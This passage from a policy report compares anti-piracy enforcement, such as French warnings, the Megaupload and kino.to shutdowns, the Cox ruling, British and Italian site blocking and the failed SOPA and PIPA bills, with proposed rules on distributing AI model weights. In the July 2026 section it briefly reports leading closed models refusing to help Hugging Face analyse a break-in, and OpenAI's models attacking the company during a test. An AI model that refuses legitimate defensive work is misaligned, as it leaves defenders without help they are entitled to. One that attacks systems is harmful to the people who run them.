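But the warnings cover only peer-to-peer sharing, so a person who switches to an illegal streaming site counts as a success. Many pirates did switch. By 2025, 80 per cent of pirates used streaming or direct downloads and only 18 per cent used peer-to-peer networks. Arcom accepts that faster internet connections may also explain part of this change. In 2025, a quarter of French internet users still said they watched, read or listened to something illegally online.

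The scheme has also conflicted with privacy law. According to the Conseil d'État's *Protecting copyright from piracy*, France's highest administrative court ruled on 30 April 2026 that the scheme breaches EU law. One reason was that Arcom did not have to ask a judge or independent body before linking a subscriber's identity to the works they had shared for a third time. The government must revise the scheme, but Arcom may keep sending the first two warnings under certain conditions. La Quadrature du Net's *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026), published by the digital rights group that brought the case, describes the ruling more broadly as an order to repeal the scheme's core provisions.

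A similar scheme for AI could identify some people who share weights, because peer-to-peer sharing reveals their internet addresses. It would not detect anyone who runs a downloaded model offline.

### What two large shutdowns achieved

Governments have also used criminal law to close whole services. On 19 January 2012 the US Justice Department shut down Megaupload, a storage service where users uploaded files and shared links to them. It accounted for about 4 per cent of the world's internet traffic. Prosecutors alleged that Megaupload had rewarded people who uploaded popular files and had earned more than $175 million from advertising and subscriptions.

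Danaher and Smith (*Gone in 60 Seconds*, 2014) studied how Megaupload's closure affected online sales and rentals of films from three major studios in 12 countries. To separate its effect from other changes that winter, they compared countries where Megaupload was popular with countries where it was much less so. In December 2011 nearly 17 per cent of internet users in Spain visited Megaupload or its sister site, compared with less than 2 per cent in the United States. If the shutdown led some pirates to pay for films, sales should have risen more in countries like Spain, and they did. For each additional percentage point of internet users who had visited the sites, weekly sales rose by a further 2.5 to 3.3 per cent.

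Across the 12 countries, digital revenue was 6.5 to 8.5 per cent higher over the next 18 weeks than it would otherwise have been. The same pattern did not appear a year later, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Danaher and Smith saw no clear sign of the gain fading, but they could not tell from 18 weeks of data whether it would last. They also did not measure cinema or DVD sales, which were far larger than digital sales at the time. Aguiar and colleagues summarise work by other researchers, who found that box office revenue fell for films that opened in few cinemas, probably because pirates had helped spread the word about them.

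German police had closed another popular site, kino.to, on 8 June 2011. It mostly linked to films and television programmes stored on other services, and it received 79 per cent of visits to unlicensed streaming sites in Germany. Aguiar and colleagues analysed a year of browsing records from 5,000 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and the UK, and compared Germany with the other three countries.

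Visits to pirate sites by kino.to's users fell by only 27 per cent. If those users had not switched to other sites, the fall should have been close to kino.to's market share. Among all the Germans in the sample, visits fell by 4.5 per cent, and by the end of the year piracy had almost returned to its earlier level. The researchers found no overall increase in visits to legal film services, cinema websites or Amazon's DVD pages.

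Publicity may have increased piracy. Germans who had never used kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to other pirate sites by about 35 per cent, mainly after reading articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. Only 100 people in the sample fell into this group, and they may already have been curious about piracy. Even so, this is better evidence than anything from the Liberator dispute that enforcement can draw attention to forbidden files. The closure also left the authorities with more sites to pursue. Two, one of them new, each took about a third of the traffic, and 17 others shared the rest.

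The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Danaher and Smith counted sales, while Aguiar and colleagues mostly counted website visits and could not see purchases made inside the iTunes program. If a small fraction of pirates began buying films, revenue in a small digital market could rise noticeably even if most of the others found another free source.

The sites also worked differently. Megaupload stored the films itself, so closing it removed the copies and broke every link to them. Most of the films that kino.to listed stayed online after the site closed, and a competitor could quickly build a new list. Megaupload's closure also led several rival storage services to restrict sharing.

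Closing a site that stores model weights would therefore probably do more than closing one that only links to them, though the people most intent on causing harm would be the most likely to look for another copy.

### The billion-dollar case against an internet provider

Record companies also turned to internet providers, which can disconnect customers who share music. One provider, Cox Communications, has about six million subscribers. MarkMonitor, which tracked illegal sharing for the record companies, sent Cox 163,148 notices over roughly two years, identifying subscribers' internet addresses. Cox responded with warnings and temporary suspensions, and could disconnect a subscriber permanently after 13 notices.

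Sony Music and the other record companies pointed out that Cox had disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement identified.

A jury found Cox liable for both vicarious and contributory infringement and awarded the record companies $1 billion. Vicarious liability applies to someone who profits directly from another person's infringement and has the power to stop it. An appeals court overturned that finding because Cox charged the same monthly fee whatever its customers did online. It upheld the finding of contributory liability because Cox had continued to serve customers it knew were infringing, but it cancelled the damages and sent the case back for a jury to set them again.

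On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing either that the provider induced infringement through specific acts, such as promoting its service as a tool for piracy, or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that some customers infringe and failing to stop them is not enough. Cox had discouraged infringement, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes.

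This rule is much narrower than the one many lower courts had applied, under which a company could be liable if it knew about an infringement and materially contributed to it. Law professor Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the Court has apparently rejected that older test. Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* (2026) predicted that the decision would affect a similar suit seeking up to $2.6 billion from Verizon.

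Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two situations. She argued that earlier decisions had allowed for liability in others, including aiding and abetting, which requires intending to help someone else commit a wrong. Judges can sometimes infer that intention from what a person knew. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable even without wanting anyone to be shot.

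General knowledge is not enough under this approach either. Sotomayor cited a 2025 decision that rejected Mexico's suit against US gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew some of their guns were sold illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that they had helped bring about. She concluded that the record companies could not prove that Cox had intended to help its customers infringe.

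She also thought the majority had undermined a 1998 law that protects internet providers from liability if they meet conditions such as having a policy of disconnecting repeat infringers. Providers have little need for that protection if they face almost no risk of liability. In her example, a customer asks for a new connection and says another provider has just cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, the new provider could accept him without any legal risk. *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, is less pessimistic and predicts that most services will keep following the 1998 rules as extra protection.

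### What a similar rule would mean for model hosts

The Cox decision governs only copyright. If someone used a downloaded model to commit fraud or make a weapon, a court would apply other laws to decide whether the site that supplied it was responsible, and a lawyer could cite Cox only by analogy. Within copyright, the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when users generate infringing material with their tools.

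If a court did apply the same test to a general model host such as Hugging Face, the site would not count as tailored to abuse, because it offers a vast number of models with lawful uses. It would be liable only if it encouraged harmful use, for example by advertising a model as a tool for fraud. It could leave a model online after thousands of complaints and still not be liable.

That result is harder to defend for a model host than for an internet provider. Cox could not tell which person in a household or coffee shop had shared a song, and its strongest response was to disconnect everyone there. A host can inspect the file it stores and delete one model without affecting the rest. Thomas mentioned that internet providers have limited knowledge and control, but he did not make his rule depend on those limits.

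Vicarious liability, which the Supreme Court left unchanged, might work better against hosts. If a site charged for access to a particular abusive model and could remove it, a court might find that the site profited directly from the abuse and had the power to stop it. A site that offered everything free or for a flat fee would have a stronger defence, as Cox did.

A site built around models altered for abuse, such as those fine-tuned to make sexual images of real people without their consent, would face a greater risk of liability. If it promoted the models for that purpose or paid people to upload them, the evidence would resemble that against Grokster, and a court could well find inducement.

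It would often be harder to show that such a site was tailored to abuse. A language model that no longer refuses dangerous requests still has ordinary uses, such as translation, and safety researchers have good reasons to study it. A site that offered only models with a single abusive function would have a weaker defence. The operator of a broader site might avoid liability for inducement by describing the same files in neutral terms, much as a file-sharing company after Grokster could stop advertising piracy without changing its software.

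Sotomayor's approach would cover a few more cases, such as a host that supplied a model to a customer who had announced a plan to commit a specific crime. But courts have been cautious about aiding-and-abetting claims outside copyright too. Her opinion describes a 2023 case in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies responsible for an attack by the Islamic State group. The plaintiffs had alleged that the companies knowingly hosted the group's propaganda and that their algorithms promoted it. The Court found the connection between the companies' conduct and the attack too weak. A victim of AI misuse would face a similar difficulty in suing a general model host, even if no court extended Cox beyond copyright.

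Congress could change this by statute. Thomas observed that when Congress wants to make one person liable for another's acts, it ordinarily says so expressly. Congress could make model hosts liable for others' acts, as proposals aimed at hosts of Chinese models would, or require hosts to remove a model after notice. Unlike the rule in Cox, such a law could account for how much a host knows and how easily it can act.

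## Blocking access to websites: what the British experiments measured

Suing a host achieves little if it is abroad or ignores the courts, but a government can still order internet providers to block the site. The United States considered such orders in SOPA and PIPA, two bills that failed in 2012. Britain has used them against pirate sites since 2011, and three rounds of its blocks provide some of the most detailed evidence on how people respond.

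### How a provider blocks a site

A website has a name, such as example.org, and a numerical address that tells other computers where to send traffic. When someone types in the name, their computer looks up the address in the domain name system (DNS). An internet provider can block a site by name, so that the lookup fails or returns a different address, or by address, so that all traffic to and from that address is discarded. Blocking by address is cruder, because thousands of unrelated websites may share one address. Neither method can block just one file on a site. People get round blocks by using another site, finding a copy of the blocked site under a new name or connecting through a VPN.

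### The three British rounds

In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) compared three rounds of blocking. In 2012 British courts ordered six internet providers, which together had 98 per cent of the market, to block The Pirate Bay. It was then the country's most popular pirate site, with a reported 3.7 million users. The same providers had to block 19 more video piracy sites in November 2013 and another 53 in November 2014.

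The data came from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. For the 2014 blocks, the researchers had monthly records for 24,620 people, from three months before to three months after. They counted visits to the blocked sites, other pirate sites, VPN sites and paid streaming services such as Netflix. For the two earlier rounds, the company would release only averages for ten groups, sorted by how often people had used the blocked sites before the block.

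The blocks covered almost everyone in Britain, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, so the researchers compared heavier and lighter users of the blocked sites. The blocks barely affected people who had rarely visited those sites, so any change in their viewing probably had another cause, such as the growing popularity of Netflix. If heavier users' viewing changed more, the blocks could explain the difference. In the 2014 data, people who had visited the sites no more than about once a month increased their use of paid streaming from 1.5 to 2.2 visits a month. The 122 heaviest users, who had averaged 85 visits a month to the blocked sites, increased theirs from 1.0 to 3.2.

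Across the whole sample, each extra monthly visit to the blocked sites before the 2014 blocks was associated with a further 1.04 per cent rise in visits to paid services. Among people the company tracked for all seven months, the figure was 1.69 per cent. The first estimate implies that the blocks raised use of paid services by an average of 7 per cent among everyone who had used the blocked sites, and the second implies 12 per cent.

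| Sites blocked | Visits to the blocked sites | Visits to other pirate sites | Use of paid streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, 2012 | Down 80–95% | Up at other torrent sites | No lasting rise |
| 19 sites, 2013 | Down 80–90% | Down at storage services, no fall at torrent sites | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, 2014 | Down 88% | Down | Up 7–12% |

The 2014 increase was small in absolute terms. After the blocks, users of the blocked sites made about 2.4 visits a month to paid services, so each user made roughly one extra visit every four to six months. The researchers also estimated that streaming services gained 44,000 to 60,000 subscribers in Great Britain, equal to 2 or 3 per cent of the number Netflix added in the UK between 2014 and 2015.

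The 2013 result is less certain because it rests on ten group averages. By the strictest test the researchers applied, chance alone would produce an effect that large about 8 per cent of the time.

After the 2012 block, heavy users of The Pirate Bay turned to VPNs and to other torrent sites, which list files that people share over BitTorrent. Piracy may still have fallen, because the heaviest users cut their visits to The Pirate Bay from 231 a month to 12 and made only 22 more visits a month to other torrent sites. But visits are an imperfect measure, since these users may have downloaded more films on each one. Even if they did watch fewer pirated films, their use of paid streaming services rose for a month at most.

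### Why blocking many sites worked better

Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Someone who loses one pirate site probably knows another. If 19 are blocked at once, they are less likely to know one that still works, and have to find a new site, learn to use it and risk downloading malware. Paying for a legal service then looks more attractive.

Another possibility is that blocking many sites frightened people by suggesting that the authorities had become stricter. The researchers tested this with the 2013 data. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of pirate site, but among unblocked sites, visits fell only at storage services, which hold the films themselves as Megaupload did, and not at torrent sites. Some of the blocked sites had listed links to films on storage services, so blocking them made those films harder to find. Torrent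 sites did not depend on these links because they have their own listings.

This supports the researchers' explanation, but the three rounds differed in more than the number of sites blocked. Netflix launched in Britain only in January 2012, so people who lost access to The Pirate Bay had fewer good paid services to turn to than people who lost access to 19 sites the following year. Blocking more sites also did not clearly produce a larger rise, since the 8 per cent rise in 2013 falls within the range for 2014.

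The study came from a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that receives gifts from the Motion Picture Association, a film industry group that campaigns for site blocking worldwide. These gifts have recently come to $1 million a year, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*. The researchers say the association has no control over their work.

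### Results from other countries

The same centre later studied India and Brazil. Indian internet providers blocked 380 pirate sites in December 2019 and another 173 in September 2020. Visits to legal services rose by 8.1 per cent after the first round and 3.1 per cent after the second. In Brazil, blocking 174 sites in July 2021 raised visits to paid streaming by 5.2 per cent, though visits to unblocked pirate sites also rose.

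None of these studies followed people for more than a few months, so the gains may have faded as users found new sites. TorrentFreak mentions an Italian study of more than two dozen sites that found people went back to piracy, as they had after kino.to closed in Germany. Danaher told TorrentFreak that longer studies are difficult because few people stay in a tracking panel for long.

Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2024), in *Controlling digital piracy via domain name system blocks*, found less benefit for the industry. They used data on 100,000 subscribers, supplied by a telecommunications company in a country that TorrentFreak believes is Portugal (*Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds*). Internet traffic from BitTorrent users fell after the blocks and did not noticeably recover. But these users did not spend significantly more on the paid services in the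 study, and their television viewing rose by only 2.5 minutes.

The country had few legal streaming services at the time, and the study did not measure their use. It also could not detect a switch to pirate streaming sites. Uploads fell more than downloads, which would fit such a switch because streaming does not require users to upload anything.

Searches for VPNs and similar tools jumped when the blocks began, so some users were plainly trying to get round them. *The Impact of DNS Blocks on Digital Piracy Activity* (Reis, Godinho de Matos and Ferreira, 2017), an earlier version of the study, found that more BitTorrent users remained active in districts where these searches were more common. The blocks also reduced piracy less in households with teenagers.

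Removing a single site can sometimes change behaviour too. In November 2015 Brazilian police shut down MegafilmesHD, which linked to films in Portuguese and had about 60 million visits a month. Danaher, Hersh and Smith (2025), in *From Bootleg to Binge*, tracked 2,557 Brazilians and found that the site's users then made 20 per cent more visits to similar pirate sites but also 6 per cent more to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix, probably because of the price. This study also came from the centre that the film industry supports. Its result suggests that losing one site changes behaviour more when the site is much more convenient than its rivals.

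### Wrongful blocking in Italy

The British study had no data on the downsides of blocking. Better evidence comes from Italy, where the communications regulator, AGCOM, runs a system called Piracy Shield, originally to stop illegal streams of football matches. Since early 2024, rights holders have entered the names and addresses of pirate sites into the system, and internet providers have had to block them within 30 minutes, without anyone at AGCOM or the providers reviewing the request first.

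The system soon blocked legitimate services by mistake. In its first month, it blocked one address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many other sites, and more than 40,000 websites became unreachable from Italy. In October 2024, a rights holder asked it to block a Google web address that Google Drive and YouTube rely on, and Italians lost both services for several hours.

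AGCOM does not publish the list of what it has blocked. In *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues reconstructed most of it from a leaked copy, which they checked against two websites where people can look up individual entries. In June 2025 they found 510 working websites that had nothing to do with streaming but were wholly or partly blocked, including those of a car mechanic, an accountant and a convent. Blocks on addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases. They also found 665 other unrelated sites that blocks had affected earlier. On average, the disruption lasted about 320 days. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not see every website and counted only those whose purpose they could identify.

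Many of these mistakes happened because addresses pass from one customer to another. A pirate streamer rents an address, the system blocks it, and the block is still in place when the next customer rents it. A Portuguese hosting company noticed a problem only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it replaced the address without learning the cause. Since October 2024, owners have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, but they first have to know about it.

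Many pirate sites may have evaded blocking by moving to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address not on the blocklist.

The benefits are much harder to establish. Italy's economy minister told parliament that the authorities had blocked 139,000 websites between February 2024 and August 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Media* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure piracy. ANSA's *Digital piracy cost Italian business €2.3 bn in 2025* (2026) reports an industry survey in which 37 per cent of Italians had pirated something in 2025, down 4 per cent on the year before. The survey can't isolate the effect of blocking, partly because Italy had also introduced fines of up to €5,000 for people who use pirated material. Vitale's *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (2026)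 reports that one of AGCOM's own commissioners, Elisa Giomi, who voted against the system, has publicly disputed the official figures.

Italy has nevertheless expanded the system to cover films and television series as well as sport, and has extended the duty to block to VPNs and to public DNS services, which people can use instead of their internet provider's. In December 2025 AGCOM fined Cloudflare, which runs one of these services, €14.25 million for failing to comply. Cloudflare's lawyers object that private companies can have a site blocked before a judge or official has looked at the request (Nemeroff and Terrell, in *Standing up for the open Internet*). An Italian court rejected the company's challenge in 2026, and Cloudflare has said it will appeal, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*.

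More careful procedures can reduce such errors. In France, Arcom has checked rights holders' requests to block sports streams, and each block has lasted for a fixed time. Sommese and colleagues think the time limit probably explains why France has had few complaints about wrongful blocking. France has since passed a bill allowing immediate blocks. They recommend that Italy stop blocking IP addresses and block domain names only while a match is on. A time limit works for football because a pirated stream loses most of its value when the match ends, but it would not work for model weights, which stay useful for much longer.

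### What blocking would do to downloads of weights

To block one open-weight model, a government would have to block the whole site that hosts it. Blocking a general host such as Hugging Face would resemble Italy's accidental block on Google Drive, because people would also lose access to a vast number of lawful models. Blocking makes more sense against sites that offer little except models altered for abuse.

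Blocking one site that offers AI models for download would probably send most of its users to other sites. Blocking many at once should deter more of the casual users, because they would have to find another copy and decide whether it was genuine and free of malware. Some of them might settle for a hosted model, whose developer can monitor use.

The British results probably overstate how well blocking would work against model weights. Someone who watches a pirated film every week needs a working site each time and may give up at any point, whereas a determined user needs to download a model only once. Even with the British blocks, between 5 and 20 per cent of visits to the blocked sites continued.

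## SOPA and PIPA: how two anti-piracy bills failed in 2012, and what that suggests for rules on distributing weights

In 2011, as British courts were ordering their first site blocks, the US Congress took up two bills that would have brought site blocking to the United States. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in May, and Representative Lamar Smith introduced the broader *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011), or SOPA, in October. Film studios and record companies supported both bills, which had sponsors from both parties, but congressional leaders shelved them in January 2012, before either chamber had voted.

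The sponsors of SOPA and PIPA wanted to reach pirate sites abroad. US agents could already seize domain names registered in the United States, and they seized 350 between June 2010 and November 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting*, but they could not seize names registered in other countries. The bills would instead have made American companies cut foreign sites off from their visitors and income.

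### What the companies would have had to do

| Business | SOPA, as introduced | PIPA, as approved in committee |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Block customers' access to the site, including by making lookups of its name fail | Make lookups of the site's name fail, by the least burdensome means |
| Search engines | Stop showing direct links to the site | Remove the site or stop linking to it |
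| Payment companies | Stop payments from US customers to the site | The same |
| Advertising companies | Stop placing adverts on the site and stop advertising it | The same |

SOPA normally gave companies five days to comply, while PIPA set no fixed deadline. Under both bills, only the attorney general could obtain orders against internet providers and search engines. SOPA also let the attorney general sue anyone who knowingly supplied a tool designed or marketed to get round the blocks.

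Both bills would have let copyright and trademark owners try to cut off a site's income. Under PIPA, they had to sue first and then get a judge's permission to serve the resulting order on payment and advertising companies. Under SOPA as introduced, they could start by sending those companies a letter accusing the site. A company that received one had five days to stop doing business with the site, unless the site's owner sent a counter-notice. In it, the owner had to deny the accusation under penalty of perjury and, if the site was foreign, accept the authority of US courts. The rights holder could then take the site to court.

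### The objections and the sponsors' replies

Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011) argued in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements* that PIPA would have interfered with DNSSEC, a system for checking that answers from the domain name system are genuine. The owner of a domain name adds a digital signature to its records, so a computer looking up a bank's website can tell whether someone has tampered with the answer. PIPA would have sent people who looked up a blocked site to a government notice. An internet provider could not sign that substitute answer on the owner's behalf, so a browser using DNSSEC would reject it. The provider could let the lookup fail, but then the browser could not tell whether a court order or an attack had caused the failure.

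The engineers also expected people to evade the blocks easily. Anyone could switch to one of tens of millions of public DNS servers, many of them abroad, and pirate sites could change a visitor's settings automatically. People who switched to untrustworthy servers would face greater security risks, and internet providers would lose data that helped them detect attacks.

Supporters replied that companies already filtered spam and malware without damaging the internet, and that engineers could adapt DNSSEC. Later studies found that blocking domain names reduced some piracy and caused few wrongful blocks, but they did not measure the security risks, which were the engineers' main objection.

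Critics also objected that a site could lose its income without a full hearing. In court cases, both bills applied the ordinary federal rule on injunctions, which requires notice to the accused except in emergencies, but SOPA's letter system bypassed the court. Supporters argued that payment and advertising companies would resist unfounded letters because every site was a paying customer. This argument is weak for small sites, which bring a card company very little money. SOPA would have protected the company from lawsuits for cutting off a site it reasonably believed was infringing. NetCoalition (2011), a group representing internet companies, pointed out that if a rights holder accused the company of ignoring a court order, it would have had to defend itself under threat of a fine.

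The bills' definitions could reach well beyond pirate sites. Under SOPA, a site could count as "dedicated to theft of U.S. property" if its operator had deliberately avoided confirming that people were probably using it to infringe. Critics feared that YouTube and Dropbox would have to monitor their users to avoid this label, which existing copyright law did not require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *The Stop Online Piracy Act* warned of major new litigation risks for such companies. PIPA's narrower definition covered sites with no significant use except infringement, and sites that people used mainly for infringement and whose operators had designed, run or marketed them for it. But both bills counted "enabling" or "facilitating" infringement, which could describe a wide range of services.

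Some critics compared the blocks to Chinese censorship. Supporters answered that US courts had long issued injunctions against copyright infringement without violating the First Amendment. They conceded that blocking a whole site over a few infringing files would raise serious free speech problems, but denied that either bill allowed it. Technology companies also expected thousands of nearly identical lawsuits, whose costs they would pass on to customers. Supporters noted that many of the same critics had predicted disaster after earlier copyright laws and rulings, and that the internet had kept growing.

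On 12 December 2011 Smith gave way on many of these points. His amended SOPA dropped the letter system and the clause about operators who avoided confirming infringement. It applied only to foreign sites, limited each order to the infringing part of a site where a court had identified one, and no longer required internet providers to make name lookups fail. Many of the later protests therefore opposed provisions that Smith had already agreed to remove, though PIPA still included name blocking.

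### The blackout of 18 January 2012

Senator Ron Wyden had been holding up PIPA since May 2011, and three other senators later joined him. In December the House Judiciary Committee spent two days on SOPA, with 60 amendments to consider, and did not finish. Senate Majority Leader Harry Reid then scheduled a first procedural vote on PIPA for 24 January.

Opponents meanwhile gathered 51,689 and 52,096 signatures on two petitions to President Obama, by the White House's count. On 14 January the White House (2012) replied that it would not support a law that reduced freedom of expression or created new cybersecurity risks. It also rejected interference with the domain name system, but still asked Congress to pass a narrower law against foreign piracy that year.

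Four days later Wikipedia, Reddit and Mozilla closed their pages for 24 hours. About 7,000 sites took part in the protest, according to *SOPA, PIPA Protest Boosted Awareness, Forced Congress to Shift Support* (Rashid, 2012). More than four million people reportedly signed Google's petition, and at the peak about 2,000 people a second were trying to phone their representatives.

The news organisation ProPublica tracked lawmakers' public positions on the two bills before and after the protest.

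| Position | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | No such category | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of the new opponents had not previously supported the bills. The number of supporters fell by only 15, while the number of lawmakers with no known position fell by 97. At least six co-sponsors withdrew support that day, and ProPublica found no new supporters. The count was rough because it relied partly on readers to report what lawmakers had said. Lawmakers listed as "leaning no" opposed the bills as written but might have accepted amended versions.

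On 20 January Reid postponed the vote on PIPA, and Smith announced moments later that his committee would postpone work on SOPA until there was wider agreement. On 23 January the Senate withdrew the motion for a vote, according to the Library of Congress's *Bill Summary & Status*, and neither bill went any further.

### Public protest or company lobbying?

The defeat may have been a victory for voters, or for internet companies that out-lobbied the entertainment industry. In *Does Public Attention Reduce the Influence of Interest Groups?*, Matter and Stutzer (2016) compared lawmakers' public statements on the bills with donations from the copyright and technology industries to test how much campaign money mattered before and after the blackout.

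Before the blackout, an extra $30,000 or so in donations from the copyright industry, relative to donations from technology companies, raised the chance that a lawmaker would publicly support the bills by about six percentage points. This estimate accounts for party differences. After the blackout, the link almost disappeared. Matter and Stutzer conclude that lawmakers tend to side with donors on issues voters ignore, but follow voters once an issue becomes prominent enough to affect their re-election.

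The donations may not have caused the earlier positions, because industries also give money to politicians who already agree with them. The study also does not fully separate protest from lobbying, since internet companies helped to organise the protest and Google's petition was a form of both. But the companies' ordinary lobbying had not been enough on its own. After months of objections from the technology industry, ProPublica could find only 31 declared opponents on the morning of the blackout. The most likely explanation is that popular websites could reach millions of people in a day, and lawmakers declared their positions when those people called.

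### What came back later

The day after the blackout, the Justice Department shut down Megaupload under existing law, so it could already reach some foreign services without SOPA. Wyden and his allies proposed the OPEN Act as a different way to deal with the rest. It would have let a federal trade agency order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with foreign pirate sites, but placed no duties on internet providers or search engines. The bill did not pass either.

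Private agreements, which the White House had encouraged in its January statement, achieved part of what the bills had aimed for. Under the Copyright Alert System, which ran from 2013 until its participants ended it in 2017, five large internet providers warned customers when rights holders linked their connections to piracy. Card companies and advertising networks also adopted procedures for dropping pirate sites after complaints. No judge reviews complaints under such private arrangements, so an accused site can have less protection than it would have had under PIPA.

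Site blocking returned to Congress in January 2025. Representative Zoe Lofgren, who had opposed SOPA, introduced the Foreign Anti-Digital Piracy Act, which would let copyright owners ask a federal court to make large internet providers and public DNS services block foreign pirate sites. That July, four senators introduced a similar bill, the Block BEARD Act. One of them, Adam Schiff, had co-sponsored SOPA while in the House. Both bills require a court order and leave out SOPA's duties for payment and advertising companies. Neither had left committee by the end of 2025, and neither appears to have become law since.

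### Proposals to restrict Chinese models

Lawmakers and officials who want to keep Chinese AI models out of the United States face a problem like the one SOPA's sponsors had. The developers are abroad, so most of the available rules apply to Americans who host or use the models.

In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American ones, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to separate American AI development from China's. It would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Downloading DeepSeek's weights could count as an import, and the penalties, borrowed from export control law, go up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The bill could punish a researcher for studying a Chinese model, whereas SOPA did not punish people for visiting a blocked site. It would also be hard to apply to a Chinese model fine-tuned by an American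 company, since nearly everything in the new version may come from the original. This bill, too, had not left committee by the end of 2025 and appears not to have become law.

The White House considered making hosts responsible instead. A possible executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. This account comes from PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, citing an Axios report of 20 July 2026 that relied on unnamed sources. Those sources said that officials who worried about stifling innovation had killed this proposal and several others.

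No host can guarantee that billions of weights contain no hidden flaw, so a cautious company would probably have removed all Chinese models. SOPA would have given payment companies a similar incentive by exposing them to penalties if they kept serving an accused site and protecting them legally if they dropped it. The order would also have been much stricter than the Supreme Court's copyright rule in *Cox*, which requires intent.

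### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The rise of Kimi K3 renewed calls for restrictions that July, and much of the technology industry objected. On 22 July, nearly 200 startups wrote to President Trump to oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models, arguing that a ban would raise small companies' costs and entrench a few American suppliers. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The number of signers roughly doubled within a day, as OpenAI, Google and others joined, and reached 77 by 28 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

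The signers accept that nobody can recall weights after release, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. A break-in at Hugging Face that month gave them an example. OpenAI's models had attacked the company during a test, and leading closed models refused to analyse the attack because they could not tell the victim from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines instead. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites this as a reason not to ban foreign models. It is only one case, and developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving verified defenders fuller access. Many signers also have money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips that people use to run downloaded models.

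Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic agrees with the signers that open weights help competition and give customers more control. It argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. But it disputes the letter's claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It wants safety tests, tighter controls on chip sales to China, and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

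Some critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

### Lessons for drafting a rule on weights

Like SOPA, a rule against Chinese models would mostly burden lawful American businesses, while the people it was meant to stop could get the same files elsewhere. The 2011 debate produced two ways to reduce that burden. PIPA applied only to sites with no significant use other than infringement. A similar test would exempt a general model host but could cover a site that offers only models altered for abuse. Smith's amendment limited orders to the infringing part of a site. This would work better for model hosts,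 which can delete a single model, than for internet providers.

The harm at stake differs between piracy and model weights. SOPA's supporters mainly wanted to protect sales, though they also warned about counterfeit medicines. Critics could reasonably argue that recovering some of those sales did not justify weakening internet security. If a published model could help someone start a pandemic, lawmakers might accept much more serious side effects, but they would still need a rule that stopped the likely attackers.

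Companies are also divided differently than in 2012, when the entertainment industry openly campaigned for the bills and internet companies campaigned against them. In July 2026 even Anthropic, the most prominent company that didn't sign the letter, opposed a ban. Uren relays an anonymous claim that leading AI companies or their allies privately lobby for a ban every three to five months, but the source named no company. A milder rule, such as compulsory testing, could split the signers, because OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models while Nvidia benefits when customers run their own.

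A blackout would also have less effect on the executive branch. Phone calls worked in 2012 because the bills needed votes from politicians who wanted to be re-elected. A president can use export controls, sanctions and government purchasing rules without a new vote in Congress. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, if they stole American technology through distillation.

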